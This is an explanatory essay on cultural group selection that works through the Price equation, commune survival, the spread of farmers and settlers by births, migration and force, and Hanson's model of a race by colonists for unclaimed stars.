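Selection works at two levels, which can favor opposite habits. Within a community, a habit spreads if it benefits the person who has it. Someone who skips the communal harvest still eats and has more time for his own children. Between communities, a habit spreads if it helps the whole community grow or last, and a village where everyone skips the harvest goes hungry. Evolutionary theorists call selection between communities *group selection*, or *cultural group selection* when the communities differ in what their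 members have learned rather than in their genes.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price published an equation that adds up the effects at both levels. Let *p* be the fraction of a community's members who cooperate, *P* the fraction of all people who do, and *W* the number of descendants a community leaves per member after one generation. Then

average *W* × change in *P* = Cov(*W*, *p*) + average of (*W* × change in *p*)

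where larger communities count for more in the averages. The covariance, Cov(*W*, *p*), is positive when communities with more cooperators grow faster. The last term is negative when cooperators lose ground to their own neighbours.

Suppose two villages have 100 people each, with 80 cooperators in Eastham and 20 in Westham. Everyone leaves one descendant plus a bonus equal to the fraction of cooperators in their village, but cooperators leave 0.2 fewer. Children behave as their parents did. In Eastham, cooperators therefore leave 1.6 descendants each and the others leave 1.8. In Westham, the figures are 1.0 and 1.2.

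| | Cooperators at the start | Cooperators a generation later |
|---|---|---|
| Eastham | 80 of 100 (80%) | 128 of 164 (78.0%) |
| Westham | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 116 (17.2%) |
| Both villages | 100 of 200 (50%) | 148 of 280 (52.9%) |

*Cooperators decline in each village and rise overall.*

The share of cooperators falls in both villages but rises overall because Eastham grows much faster. In the equation, the covariance is 0.072 and the last term is −0.032. Their sum, 0.040, divided by the average *W* of 1.4, gives the rise of 2.9 percentage points.

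If the villages stay closed and nothing else changes, the fraction of cooperators peaks at about 60% after five generations. It then falls towards zero, because by then most people live in Eastham, where cooperators' share is still shrinking. Group selection can sustain cooperation only if something stops the decline inside each group or keeps creating new differences between groups.

The equation can also separate a community's growth from growth in the number of people who hold its values. Suppose a sect's 100 members raise 300 children, and 60 of the children leave but still want families as large as their parents did. The sect has grown to 240 members, while the number of people who want large families has tripled to 300. If we group people by their parents' community instead of their own, the last term is zero for this value because all the children kept it.

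### Why communities stay different

Most biologists gave up on group selection as a general explanation of animal behaviour in the 1960s, partly because animals that move between groups soon make the groups genetically alike. How much difference is enough follows from the Price equation. Let *F* be the fraction of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups rather than within them. Cooperation becomes more common overall when

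benefit to the group ÷ cost to the individual > (1 − *F*)/*F*

The benefit here is how much more a group grows when everyone cooperates than when nobody does, which is 0.8 in the example. The cost is 0.2, so the ratio of benefit to cost is 4. The villages start with an *F* of 0.36, which requires a ratio of only about 1.8.

Real societies are much more alike than Eastham and Westham. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* (Mesoudi 2018) cites an average *F* of 0.08 for answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll. At that value, cooperation would need to benefit the group about 11.5 times as much as it harms the individual. Genetic differences between societies are less than a tenth as large, so group selection is much less likely to favor a genetic tendency to cooperate, which would need a ratio above 120.

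But people also move. In studies of places as different as !Kung villages in southern Africa and villages in Oxfordshire, between a tenth and a third of people left the community they were born in. If a tenth of people move at random in each generation and keep their old customs, *F* among communities that began completely different falls to 0.1 in about eleven generations.

Migrants can adopt local customs, though they can't change their genes. Mesoudi assumed that newcomers conform, meaning that if 70% of the people they meet follow a custom, their chance of adopting it is higher than 70%. In his simulations, surprisingly little conformity kept groups about as different as real ones are. Studies of immigrants suggest that they do change, but slowly and unevenly. In the United States, 23 of 26 attitudes had moved at least halfway to the local norm by the fourth generation. Children of Bangladeshi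 immigrants to Britain had moved about halfway on how much they put the group before the individual, but they were nearly as religious as their parents. Religion matters more than most traits here because it affects how many children people have and whether they stay.

Punishment can counter the decline of cooperation within a group. If Eastham fined people who skipped the harvest, and the fine cancelled out what they gained by skipping it, the share of cooperators would stop falling. But punishment can uphold almost any custom, including useless and harmful ones, so different communities may settle on very different rules. Dialect, dress and other marks of membership help people decide whom to copy and trust, which slows borrowing from outsiders.

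### Conquest and dispersal

A custom that helps its group can spread in four ways. The group may conquer others. Groups without the custom may fail, and their members disperse. Outsiders may imitate the group, or outsiders may move to it.

The best-known estimate of how fast the more violent routes work comes from New Guinea. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used anthropologists' records to count how often clans there disappeared. According to Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*, about 18% of clans among the Mae Enga, a highland people, went extinct in each 25-year generation. Across the peoples studied, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. A clan typically ended when it lost a war and its members went to live with relatives in other clans.

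Soltis, Boyd and Richerson concluded that a custom that helped groups survive would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose clans without the custom have a 16.7% chance of extinction per generation, clans with it never die out, and the survivors fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The custom then has a growth advantage of about 0.7 percentage points a year, and spreads from 1% of clans to 50% in about 630 years.

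Even this is probably too fast. Turchin points out that the warring clans mostly belonged to the same people and shared a language and customs, so the loss of a clan rarely ended a culture. More than a thousand languages survive on the island. The clan count also leaves out the values that refugees took with them.

Turchin thinks selection by war was much stronger on the plains of Eurasia. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulates Africa and Eurasia as a grid of squares 100 km wide, in which every farming square starts as an independent state. States can acquire costly institutions that hold large populations together, such as professional bureaucracies, but they tend to lose them. Larger states with more of these institutions win more wars, though mountains protect defenders. The losers may adopt the winner's institutions,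 and this becomes more likely as chariots and cavalry spread from the steppe and make defeat more decisive.

The researchers compared the results with maps of where large states existed between 1500 BC and AD 1500. The model accounted for 65% of the variation, but only 16% without the spread of military technology. It has 12 adjustable parameters and 7,941 data points, but far fewer independent observations, because an empire covers many neighbouring squares. The maps also record the size of states and not their institutions, so they are good evidence that large states formed where mounted warfare was intense, but much weaker evidence that war selected for bureaucracies and schools. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) later found that a long history of farming also predicted large states, while the natural productivity of the land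 did not.

### Moving to a better society

Migration can select between societies without anyone being killed. Boyd and Richerson proposed this in a *Nature* essay, which Hawks discusses in *How much was migration a creative force for culture change?*, and published a model in 2009. They start from the observation that people tend to leave poor, violent and unjust societies for richer, safer and fairer ones. If the newcomers adopt local customs, the customs that made the place attractive gain followers.

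How far attractive customs spread depends on how strongly people adapt to the customs around them. If adaptation is strong enough to keep societies different, most people end up with the attractive customs, but the others never disappear. If migration overwhelms adaptation, the outcome also depends on the societies' initial sizes, so a small society with excellent customs may lose them because its immigrants bring different ones.

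Free movement helps cooperators in some models and harms them in others. *Environmentally Driven Migration in a Social Network Game* describes a simulation by Ichinose and Arita in which individuals leave groups that treat them badly. Cooperators suffer most from bad neighbours, so they leave more often and end up together. In Mesoudi's simulations, when people move to wherever rewards are higher, non-cooperators join cooperative groups and destroy the cooperation there, unless the groups punish them strongly enough. A free-association framework partly addresses this problem by letting communities refuse applicants.

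### Which communes last

Communes are small-scale examples of group selection without conquest, and most fail quickly. Among 143 American communes that operated between 1776 and 1900, 63% of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. Richard Sosis made a similar comparison in 2000 and found that a secular commune's yearly risk of breaking up was as much as four times that of a religious one.

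Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, asked whether strict rules were the reason. They counted the burdensome demands that 83 nineteenth-century communes made of their members, such as giving up certain foods or possessions. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, which is consistent with Iannaccone's account of strict churches, but secular communes got no such benefit from strictness. Perhaps strict rules bind members together only if the members think the rules are sacred.

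The advantage of religion is less clear in recent data. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Christopher Bader, Carson Mencken and James Parker, 2006) followed 454 communes from a directory that lists only non-violent groups whose members are free to leave, similar to the communities in the framework. Between 1995 and 2000, 86% of the religious communes and 78% of the secular ones survived, but religion had no statistically significant effect after controlling for other differences. Communes did better if they were larger, older or owned their land. Charging a fee to join, sharing income and eating together made no clear difference.

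They conclude that religion has no simple, direct effect on survival, but their results don't quite establish that. The estimated effect was still positive, multiplying the odds of survival by about 1.5, and with only 233 communes in the final analysis, they could easily have missed a real effect. Controlling for age may also hide part of the effect, if religious communes are older because religion helped them last.

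About 4% of the communes dissolved each year, or nearly 8% if the 96 that the researchers couldn't trace had all dissolved, compared with about 0.8% of Mae Enga clans. Peaceful selection between communities can therefore be several times faster than selection by tribal war. But the average commune had 18 members, and one that survives for a century without growing or inspiring imitators has not changed the mix of values much. The Hutterites, who share their property and belong to the same religious tradition as the Amish, have both survived and spread. They have had large families, and a colony divides in two when it reaches about 150 people.

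### Hayek on customs that spread

The economist Friedrich Hayek put group selection at the centre of his defence of markets. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he argued that nobody designed customs such as private property, honest dealing and keeping contracts, and that few people understood what they were for. In his account, the customs spread because groups that followed them could feed more people. These groups had more surviving children and attracted more outsiders, while other groups shrank or copied them.

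The economist Viktor Vanberg objected in 1986 that Hayek had not explained why such customs survive inside a group, where a cheat may do better than his honest neighbours. For many market customs, a reasonable answer is that a merchant known for honesty gets more business. That makes the last term of the Price equation zero or positive, and the custom would spread even without competition between groups.

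A more basic objection is that growth doesn't show that a custom is good. Slave-owning colonies also grew rich through property and contract, and a rule that keeps girls out of school may raise the birth rate. Hayek granted this, remarking that cockroaches have also survived for a long time. He also argued that the world could not feed its present population without markets. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what would happen if people abandoned markets, and it would be just as true if markets had spread by accident.

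When adults who know the alternatives choose to join a group, that is some evidence that life there is good, at least for people like them. Growth by birth is much weaker evidence, because children don't choose the group they are born into.

### Doubts about cultural group selection

Critics of the theory mostly accept that groups compete, but doubt that this explains why people cooperate. Experiments offer little support for conformity as the main mechanism. In games played for money, people who can see one another's earnings often copy the highest earners, who tend to be the selfish ones. Defenders of the theory have come to rely more on punishment as an explanation, but punishing people is unpleasant, and individuals do better by leaving it to others. Many villages solve this problem by letting whoever catches an offender keep the fine. Self-interest then sustains their rules without group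 selection.

People also design rules on purpose. In the 1970s, fishermen at Alanya in Turkey were overfishing and fighting over the best sites. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described how they worked out a rota over about ten years of trial and error, without pressure from a rival town. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, argue that the design of rules largely reflects who can enforce what, so a rule may serve the whole group or only its most powerful members.

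Defenders of group selection can reply that these accounts explain where good rules come from, but not which rules spread. If other towns copy Alanya's rota because it works, that is selection between groups, whatever the fishermen's motives. The reply seems right on this point, but a different criticism is harder to answer.

Differences between groups may come from their circumstances rather than their culture. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace found that villages of a single Indian people varied widely in how much they cooperated, depending on features such as village size. If a community cooperates because it is small, its habits will change as it grows, so its success will not spread them.

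The argument from unequal growth requires communities to keep their different customs long enough for growth to matter, but it doesn't require group selection to have made humans cooperative. Alanya is a difficult case for the argument because a town that can rewrite its rules in ten years need not lose to a better-run neighbour over five hundred years.

### Selection without force

A framework that bans force prevents communities from conquering one another. If Turchin and his colleagues are right that war stopped states from losing their more demanding institutions, the threat of losing members would have to replace war as the safeguard. Instead of being defeated in war, a community with corrupt courts would lose residents, provided that they could afford to leave.

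When people can move easily, a community can grow quickly by attracting outsiders. If a community with 1% of all people draws in 0.1% of outsiders a year, it grows by about 10% a year, much faster than it could through births alone, even with very large families.

Whether people would move in such numbers depends on where they start. Immigrants make up about 13% of Britain's population and close to 30% of Switzerland's and Australia's, so migration between open societies can easily outweigh differences in births. Migration offsets births much less in closed communities such as the Haredim, who keep most of their young people. Being pleasant and well run may therefore matter at least as much as wanting to expand for communities that people can readily leave, while communities that are hard to leave face much less of this pressure.

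Free movement may also select against hostility to outsiders. *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited* (De, Gelfand and colleagues, 2015) presents models in which hostility falls sharply as people become more mobile, because they come to treat others as individuals rather than as group members. Communities whose creed depends on hating their neighbours would then have more trouble keeping followers.

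A community can be attractive without being admirable. One that admits only healthy, skilled adults will be rich and peaceful partly because other communities paid to raise them and will care for the people it turns away. Alexander's tax on people who use a community's schools and then leave would recover some of that cost.

Selective admission also limits growth. A cooperative community that admits everyone who applies may lose the habits that attracted them, but careful selection leaves most applicants outside. The community can spread its way of life further by helping those applicants found their own communities and sending enough experienced members to pass on the customs, much as a Hutterite colony does when it divides.

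## How farmers and settlers displaced slower-growing societies

When a Hutterite colony divides, it buys land for the new colony. For most of history, growing communities moved onto neighboring land without paying for it, and slower-growing people were often already using it. Farmers spread across Europe and much of Africa this way over thousands of years. In the nineteenth century, Nuer cattle herders and English-speaking settlers took over large territories within a few generations. These are among the biggest cases of fast-growing societies displacing slower-growing ones. But births, disease, force and imitation all played a part, and of these, a free-association framework forbids only force.

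### The wave of advance

In the 1970s the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza applied a model from population biology, the *wave of advance*, to early farming. In the model, farmers' numbers grow at a rate *r* wherever land is plentiful, and each generation settles some distance from its parents in a random direction. The quantity *D* measures this movement. If children typically settle 42 km from their parents and a generation lasts thirty years, *D* is 42²/(4 × 30), or about 15 square km a year.

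Ahead of the front, farmers thin out with distance *x* roughly as e^(−*λx*), where *λ* is larger if they thin out more sharply. At any spot there, births raise the density of farmers at a rate *r*, and arrivals from the more crowded side raise it at a rate *Dλ*². A front that moves at speed *v* raises it at a rate *λv*. Setting these equal gives *v* = *r*/*λ* + *Dλ*. The lowest possible value of this expression is the speed that farmers settle into if they start from a limited area:

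*v* = 2 × √(*rD*)

With *r* at 0.03 a year and *D* at 15 square km a year, the front advances about 1.3 km a year. Doubling the growth rate makes it only 41% faster.

Territory also grows much more slowly than the families at its edge. Farmers who occupy a circle 1,000 km in radius and advance 1.3 km a year enlarge their territory by only about 0.3% a year, because everyone behind the front has run out of empty land. The same limit will matter in Hanson's race for unclaimed stars.

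Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza used radiocarbon dates from 53 early farming sites to estimate that farming spread across Europe at about 1 km a year. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, repeated the estimate with 735 sites and got 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. Their model also allows for the years children spend at home before they move, which lowers the predicted speed in the example above from 1.3 to about 0.9 km a year. With growth rates and migration distances from anthropological studies, the model predicts 0.6 to 1.1 km a year. Farming took more than 3,000 years to reach north-western Europe, whereas a community whose annual growth rate stayed three percentage points above everyone else's would grow from 1% of people to half in about 150 years.

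The match suggests that births and short moves were enough to spread farming across the continent. It doesn't show what happened to the foragers who already lived there, because any who took up farming would have joined the same front.

### Replacement and adoption in Europe

Ancient DNA gives more direct evidence. Between 6500 and 4000 BC, descendants of farmers from western Anatolia, in modern Turkey, mixed with Europe's foragers. The newcomers' ancestry replaced 70% to 100% of the local ancestry, according to Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*.

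LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated the spread of farming across Europe and looked for the rate of conversion to farming that best fits the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans. They estimate that about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year, which would have made farming spread only 0.5% faster. If five in a thousand had done so, farming would have spread at nearly the same speed, but the farmers' ancestry would not have spread across Europe. Foraging would have disappeared either way, although the family lines of foragers who converted continued among the farmers.

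No one knows why so few foragers converted to farming. They may have refused, or farmers may have kept them out. LaPolice and colleagues add that some of those who converted may have had no choice.

In the simplest version of this model, farmers and foragers grow at the same rate when land is plentiful, and farmers prevail because the same land supports about twenty times as many of them. Farmers could therefore displace foragers without wanting larger families. Farming could also spread without making people better off. LaPolice and colleagues note that researchers have linked the adoption of farming to poorer nutrition and more infectious disease.

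Evidence that farmers displaced foragers by force or epidemics is limited. Central Europe has massacre sites from about 7,000 years ago, but the known victims were mostly farmers. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) modelled 67 ancient genomes and inferred that farmers and foragers competed little along the route through the Balkans and central Europe, and mixed more as generations passed. *Admixture as a source for HLA variation in Neolithic European farming communities* reports viral DNA in only two early farmers, but DNA sequencing can't detect measles or influenza, which are RNA viruses.

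In several places, local people took up food production and stayed where they were. Foragers in Anatolia became farmers before farming reached Europe. At one site in what is now Tunisia, people adopted sheep, goats and cattle about 7,000 years ago but grew no crops and kept eating land snails. Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025), in *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb*, found that about three-quarters to nine-tenths of these herders' ancestry was local. *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* concludes that herding in southern Africa also spread mainly by adoption.

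In the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse, people kept hunting and fishing while doing some farming, and about half of their ancestry still came from foragers 3,000 years after that had stopped being true in most of Europe. All 43 men whom Olalde and colleagues tested from the earlier part of this period had male-line ancestry typical of foragers, while most maternal lines came from farmers. Women from farming families had apparently joined forager communities.

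These communities probably lasted because their land did not suit the newcomers' kind of farming. Around 2500 BC, a new population replaced more than 80% of the local ancestry. As it expanded, it also replaced at least 90% of the ancestry of Britain's farmers, whose ancestors had displaced the foragers there.

### The Bantu expansion

Bantu-speaking peoples began to spread from western Africa between 6,000 and 4,000 years ago. Fortes-Lima, Burgarella and colleagues (2023), in *The genetic legacy of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa*, report that about 350 million people now speak more than 500 Bantu languages across 9 million square km. Much of the population growth is recent, so the area is a better measure of the ancient expansion than the number of speakers. Genetic diversity declines with distance from western Africa, as expected if small groups repeatedly broke away to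 settle farther on.

Isern and Fort (2019), in *Assessing the importance of cultural diffusion in the Bantu spread*, estimate that farming spread from Africa's Great Lakes at 0.6 to 1.3 km a year eastwards and 1.5 to 2.3 km a year southwards. They conclude that migration drove both expansions, though more local people, perhaps herders, may have joined the southern one. Before this expansion, Bantu speakers near the lakes had learned ironworking, herding and cereal farming, possibly from neighbours. If so, part of the fastest-growing society's advantage came from methods it had copied.

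Migrants displaced more local people in some regions than in others. Present-day Malawians may have no ancestry from the area's earlier foragers, but that estimate uses modern people from Sierra Leone as a stand-in for ancient Bantu speakers. Fortes-Lima and colleagues found substantial local ancestry in other regions. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* describes two people who lived within the last 600 years and had only ancient southern African ancestry. Some communities therefore had few or no children with newcomers for at least 700 years after the earliest mixing found in the region. Genetic data can't show whether these communities kept apart by choice, or how often migrants drove foragers off their land.

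### The Nuer and the Dinka

The Nuer, who herd cattle in what is now South Sudan, quadrupled their territory between about 1820 and 1890, or about 2% growth a year, largely at the expense of the neighbouring Dinka. Since the Dinka also kept cattle in similar country, differences in land and livelihood explain less here than in Europe. Kelly (1985), in *Nuer Conquest*, traces the expansion partly to marriage customs. A Nuer groom's family had to hand over more cattle than a Dinka groom's family did, so the Nuer kept larger herds and needed more pasture. *Ecology and Conquest* (1990) criticizes this model after comparing its predictions with the available figures.

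If Kelly is right, this is the clearest of the four cases in which a community expanded because of its customs rather than its crops or luck. But the Nuer got the extra pasture by conquest.

After the fighting, many Dinka became Nuer. Johnson's *Tribal Boundaries and Border Wars* (1982) describes how individual Dinka entered Nuer society in the conquered areas. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard estimated that as many as 75% of the Lou Nuer, one of the larger Nuer groups, were of Dinka descent. At that figure, the group would have been four times as large as its members of Nuer descent alone, even if Nuer and Dinka had the same birth rates. The Dinka were not choosing freely between two communities, because the Nuer had just taken their pasture, though some may have preferred Nuer life.

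### English-speaking settlers

Belich (2009) reports in *Replenishing the Earth* that the number of English-speakers rose from 12 million in 1780 to 200 million in 1930, or by 1.9% a year. World population grew from roughly 0.9 billion to 2 billion, so English-speakers' share rose from a little over 1% to nearly 10%. In the share formula, that is a growth advantage of about 1.4 percentage points a year for 150 years.

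Large families explain part of this growth, since white American women averaged about seven children in 1800. Adoption of English explains another part, because millions of immigrants from Germany, Italy and elsewhere had children who grew up speaking it. Migration opened up the land that made such growth possible. *Replenishing the Earth*, a New Zealand Books review of Belich, puts the number who resettled at 36 million, including Americans who moved west.

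To explain settlers' success, Belich emphasizes cheaper mass transport, a new enthusiasm for emigration and a boom mentality on the frontier. He denies that it came from racial, cultural or institutional superiority. Argentina, Siberia and Manchuria had similar booms, which is good evidence that explosive settlement didn't depend on distinctively English-speaking values. Enthusiasm for emigration is an expansionist value, but it seems to have spread once moving became easier.

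Disease and force cleared much of the land of its earlier inhabitants. Governor Arthur Phillip estimated that smallpox killed half of the Aboriginal people around Sydney in 1789, a year after the first British settlers landed. Māori numbered perhaps 100,000 when James Cook reached New Zealand in 1769. By the 1896 census there were about 42,000 Māori and some 700,000 settlers. The colonial government had by then confiscated more than a million hectares of Māori land.

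### What enforced rights would have changed

| Expansion | Births and food supply | Disease | Force | Joining or imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers in Europe | Main cause | Little evidence | Extent unknown | Rare at first, then more common |
| Bantu speakers | Probably the main cause | Unknown | Extent unknown | Varied by region |
| Nuer | Disputed | No clear role | Main cause | Large |
| English-speaking settlers | Large | Large | Large | Large among immigrants |

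*Likely importance of four causes of expansion.*

A framework that banned force and protected each community's territory would have stopped the Nuer conquest and the confiscations in New Zealand. English-speakers would have had to buy any land they wanted for their growing families.

Buying land is peaceful only if someone enforces the contract. In 1848 the British Crown bought a large part of New Zealand's South Island from the Ngāi Tahu people for £2,000, then failed to set aside all the reserves it had promised them.

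Epidemics would have spread even if force had been banned, though controlling who may enter can sometimes stop them. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept influenza out with a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of it. Western Samoa let an infected ship dock, and about a fifth of its people died.

The European foragers are the hardest case because the outcome depends on what counts as owning land. A forest that fed 50 foragers might have fed 1,000 farmers, and it could have looked empty to those farmers. Nozick allows people to claim unowned land only if this leaves nobody worse off than if the land had stayed open to all. By that test, farmers who cleared a forest owed compensation to the people who hunted there, and could probably have provided it from their much larger harvest.

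If the rules had instead treated hunting grounds as territory, the front would have stopped wherever foragers refused to sell. Even then, foragers who kept half of Europe would have been less than 5% of its people, because farmers lived at twenty times their density. An existential utopian could accept that result, since foraging would have survived for those who wanted it. But the foragers would have had almost no say in a common government elected by headcount.

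The European case is strong evidence that growth can override people's preferences about how to live. Foragers could rarely keep foraging for long on land that neighbours could farm, even if they wanted to and had a good life. The European case is weaker evidence about which values would spread in a free-association framework, because most of the farmers' and settlers' advantage came from crops, iron, ships and immunity to disease, which people with very different values could have had. The Nuer are a possible exception, but their marriage customs would have spread much more slowly if the Nuer had needed to rent pasture.

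None of these societies lived under a common authority that reliably protected the slower-growing side. The United States came close to promising such protection in a 1791 treaty that guaranteed the Cherokee their remaining land. Georgia's population then grew sixfold in forty years, and its settlers wanted that land. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the federal government forced most of the Cherokee to leave in 1838. The Cherokee, unlike Georgia's white men, could not vote for that government. Fast-growing communities could put similar pressure on Alexander's UniGov.

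## Hanson's model of a race for unclaimed stars

Georgia's settlers wanted land the Cherokee were already using. As far as anyone knows, nobody is using the stars, so communities could expand among them for millions of years without taking anything by force. They would compete for the *cosmic endowment*, all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked what kind of people would lead such an expansion. He mainly wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations, but his reasoning also applies to people who set out from Earth.

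### Seeds and oases

Hanson describes space as a near-empty desert with a few *oases*, such as stars. A *seed* is a probe that carries what it needs to start a colony at an empty oasis. The colony grows and eventually launches its own seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, so each one goes to whoever lands first. This assumption is reasonable at the edge of the expansion, because an authority on Earth would struggle to stop a seed already flying away at a large fraction of the speed of light.

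Colonists in the model have varied values, and each colony acts on its own. Technology has stopped improving, so nobody gets ahead by inventing a better engine. If the race goes on long enough, the colonists at the front will be those whose values led them and their ancestors to move fastest. This is the same argument as the one from unequal growth, with speed in place of birth rates or savings.

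### Why only one seed survives

Let *G* be the average number of seeds that a colony delivers alive to the next oases. Then

*G* = *R*(*T* − *x*/*v*) / (*C* × *A*)

Here *T* is the time from one landing to the next, *x* is the distance a seed flies, and *v* is its speed. The flight takes *x*/*v* years, which leaves *T* − *x*/*v* years for the colony to grow before it launches. *R* is the amount of resources the colony has left by then, after using some for a launching site. Each seed takes *C* resources to build, so the colony can launch *R*/*C* seeds. Dust and breakdowns destroy many seeds on the way, so the colony must launch *A* seeds for one to arrive. Faster and tougher seeds take more resources to build, and longer flights raise *A*.

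Suppose that seeds fly 10 light years at a tenth of the speed of light, which takes 100 years, and that one in 40 arrives. A colony grows quickly at first and then more slowly.

| Years at each stop | Seeds launched | Seeds that arrive (*G*) | Speed of advance (*x*/*T*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.067*c* |
| 90 | 40 | 1 | 0.053*c* |
| 100 | 50 | 1.25 | 0.050*c* |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 0.009*c* |

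*An invented example, with speeds as fractions of the speed of light,* c.

Colonists who stop for 50 years at each star would outrun everyone, but their numbers fall by three-quarters in each generation and they soon die out. Those who stop for 1,000 years multiply a hundredfold each time, but by then other people have settled most of the stars ahead. Colonists who stop for 100 years have a few seeds to spare, so they could leave earlier and still keep up their numbers. A lineage that leaves after 90 years reaches each new star first, while producing just enough seeds to replace itself.

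The colonists at the front are therefore those with the highest *x*/*T* that keeps *G* at least 1. If *G* were above 1, someone could fly a little farther or leave a little sooner without dying out, and their descendants would pull ahead. This continues until *G* falls to 1, when on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another, however many the colony launches.

Different ways of growing can select for quite different people. A community that simply loved having descendants would lose this race because it would stop to raise more of them, just as the uploads in Hanson's labour market who copy themselves without restraint fall behind those who invest.

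In a million years, colonists who stop for 100 years at a time advance 50,000 light years, while those who stop for 1,000 years advance about 9,000. The faster colonists travel 5.5 times as far and, because volume depends on the cube of distance, reach about 166 times as much space. Inside the Milky Way, which is a fairly flat disc, the ratio would be closer to the square of 5.5, or about 30. Both ratios stay fixed as long as the advantage in speed is steady, whereas a steady advantage in births or savings compounds forever.

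Hanson also works out when colonists at the front should launch. If each light year is equally dangerous, every doubling in the number of seeds offsets the losses from the same extra distance. While the doublings keep coming faster, colonists do better to wait for the next one, so none should leave until growth at the oasis starts to slow. Hanson infers that people who want their descendants to win the race should stay in the solar system until economic growth there, which has long been accelerating, starts to slow.

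Under the same assumption, colonists benefit greatly from protecting their seeds. If a colony must launch a trillion ordinary seeds for one to arrive, it needs only a million seeds that face half the danger per light year, and only a thousand if the danger is halved again. Colonists would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on each seed to halve the danger the first time.

### Behind the front

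A seed falls behind if it has the bad luck to land late or at a poor star. Hanson assumes that its descendants, like their ancestors, still want to have descendants near the front. They find more of the oases ahead occupied, so they devote more resources to finding out which are still free. They also stay longer at each stop and accept stars that the leaders passed over.

Colonists leave some oases empty, because below some rate of growth a colony has too little chance of catching up to be worth founding. This could be why our solar system shows no trace of visitors, even if a wave of colonists once passed it. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the tree trunks. In his account, most starlight and most of the mass of stars could be left unused in the same way, because they take too long to turn into new seeds.

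Hanson finds that colonists in a steadily moving wave discount the future heavily if waiting makes them fall behind, but not at all if their returns keep up with the wave. They value a landing a million years from now as much as one today if both are the same distance behind the front. They are patient only about their position relative to the front, unlike investors who survive market selection, who are patient about wealth.

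A slower group might follow with different values and live on what the leaders left. If it started from the same place and moved at less than 79% of the leaders' speed, it would have reached less than half of their volume, because 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. In the example with stops of 1,000 years, it would have reached 0.6% of that volume. Hanson says he has not studied such followers carefully, and considers this perhaps the most serious gap in the paper.

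Hanson lists several other simplifications. In the model, stars and dust are spread evenly through space, although both are actually clumped. The model also leaves out property rights, other forms of cooperation between colonies, and how values drift among people far behind the front. Another assumption fails if every light year is exactly equally dangerous and colonists care only about average results. A seed would then always do better by flying on to a less crowded region, so no seed would ever land.

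### Life on the frontier and the colonists who stay

Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described how people near the edge of such a wave might live a million years from now. Their lives would be hard, because a lineage that spends much on luxuries falls behind one that spends everything on growth and travel. Hanson thinks such people could still be happy, as many poor farmers have been, and says he is neither recommending this future nor warning against it. He thinks there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

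That forecast is modest because the selection works only if colonists pass on their personalities, the personalities vary enough to affect speed, and there are many generations. To allow for many generations, Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light years in a single flight. He also assumes that settling neighbouring stars together saves little, since otherwise the rich regions behind the front could compete with it, as old countries have competed with frontier settlements on Earth.

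Selection could still favor cooperation, because lineages whose members agree not to aim at the same star waste fewer seeds. These lineages could slowly gain a larger share of the front without conquering others. This kind of group selection might produce colonists who are very considerate to their own group and indifferent to everyone else.

But most settled space will eventually lie far behind the front, where selection is much weaker. If a few people stay behind after a colony launches its seeds, leaving them some equipment takes almost nothing from the lineage at the front, and they can soon fill the empty stars nearby. Hanson thinks this would change such regions "from dead and empty to lively and full". He expects a developed colony to need far fewer resources to defend itself than an invader would need to attack it, so whoever stays first could keep the region indefinitely.

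The race therefore selects strongly for how people travel and only weakly for how they live after the front has passed. Hanson expects the habits of those who stay behind to be somewhat arbitrary. This seriously limits the argument from unequal growth, because the values that eventually govern most of the territory need not be the ones that won the race. But only lineages that keep up with the front can leave settlers behind it, so a community that refused to race would have none there.

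Hanson adds that colonists can escape common rules only once economic growth near Earth slows. Before then, a later and better-equipped expedition could overtake anyone who left against the rules. Afterward, people who leave fast enough are beyond the reach of rewards or punishments from home. If a common government such as Alexander's UniGov wanted rules for the stars, it would have to enforce them from the first serious launches.

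### Postponing everything except the race

Some of Hanson's critics think that a civilization with better aims could keep up almost perfectly with pure expanders, rivals that want nothing except further expansion. For example, a civilization that wants to fill star systems with happy people could race exactly as the pure expanders do and leave the happy lives until later. Its seeds would only need to carry an instruction to stop racing once no empty stars remain within reach.

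That instruction would barely slow a seed, which already needs an AI to run it, maps of the stars and a vast store of engineering knowledge. It might add a billionth to the seed's data and reduce its speed by a trillionth. After ten billion light years, the civilization would be about a hundredth of a light year behind, far less than the difference luck would make.

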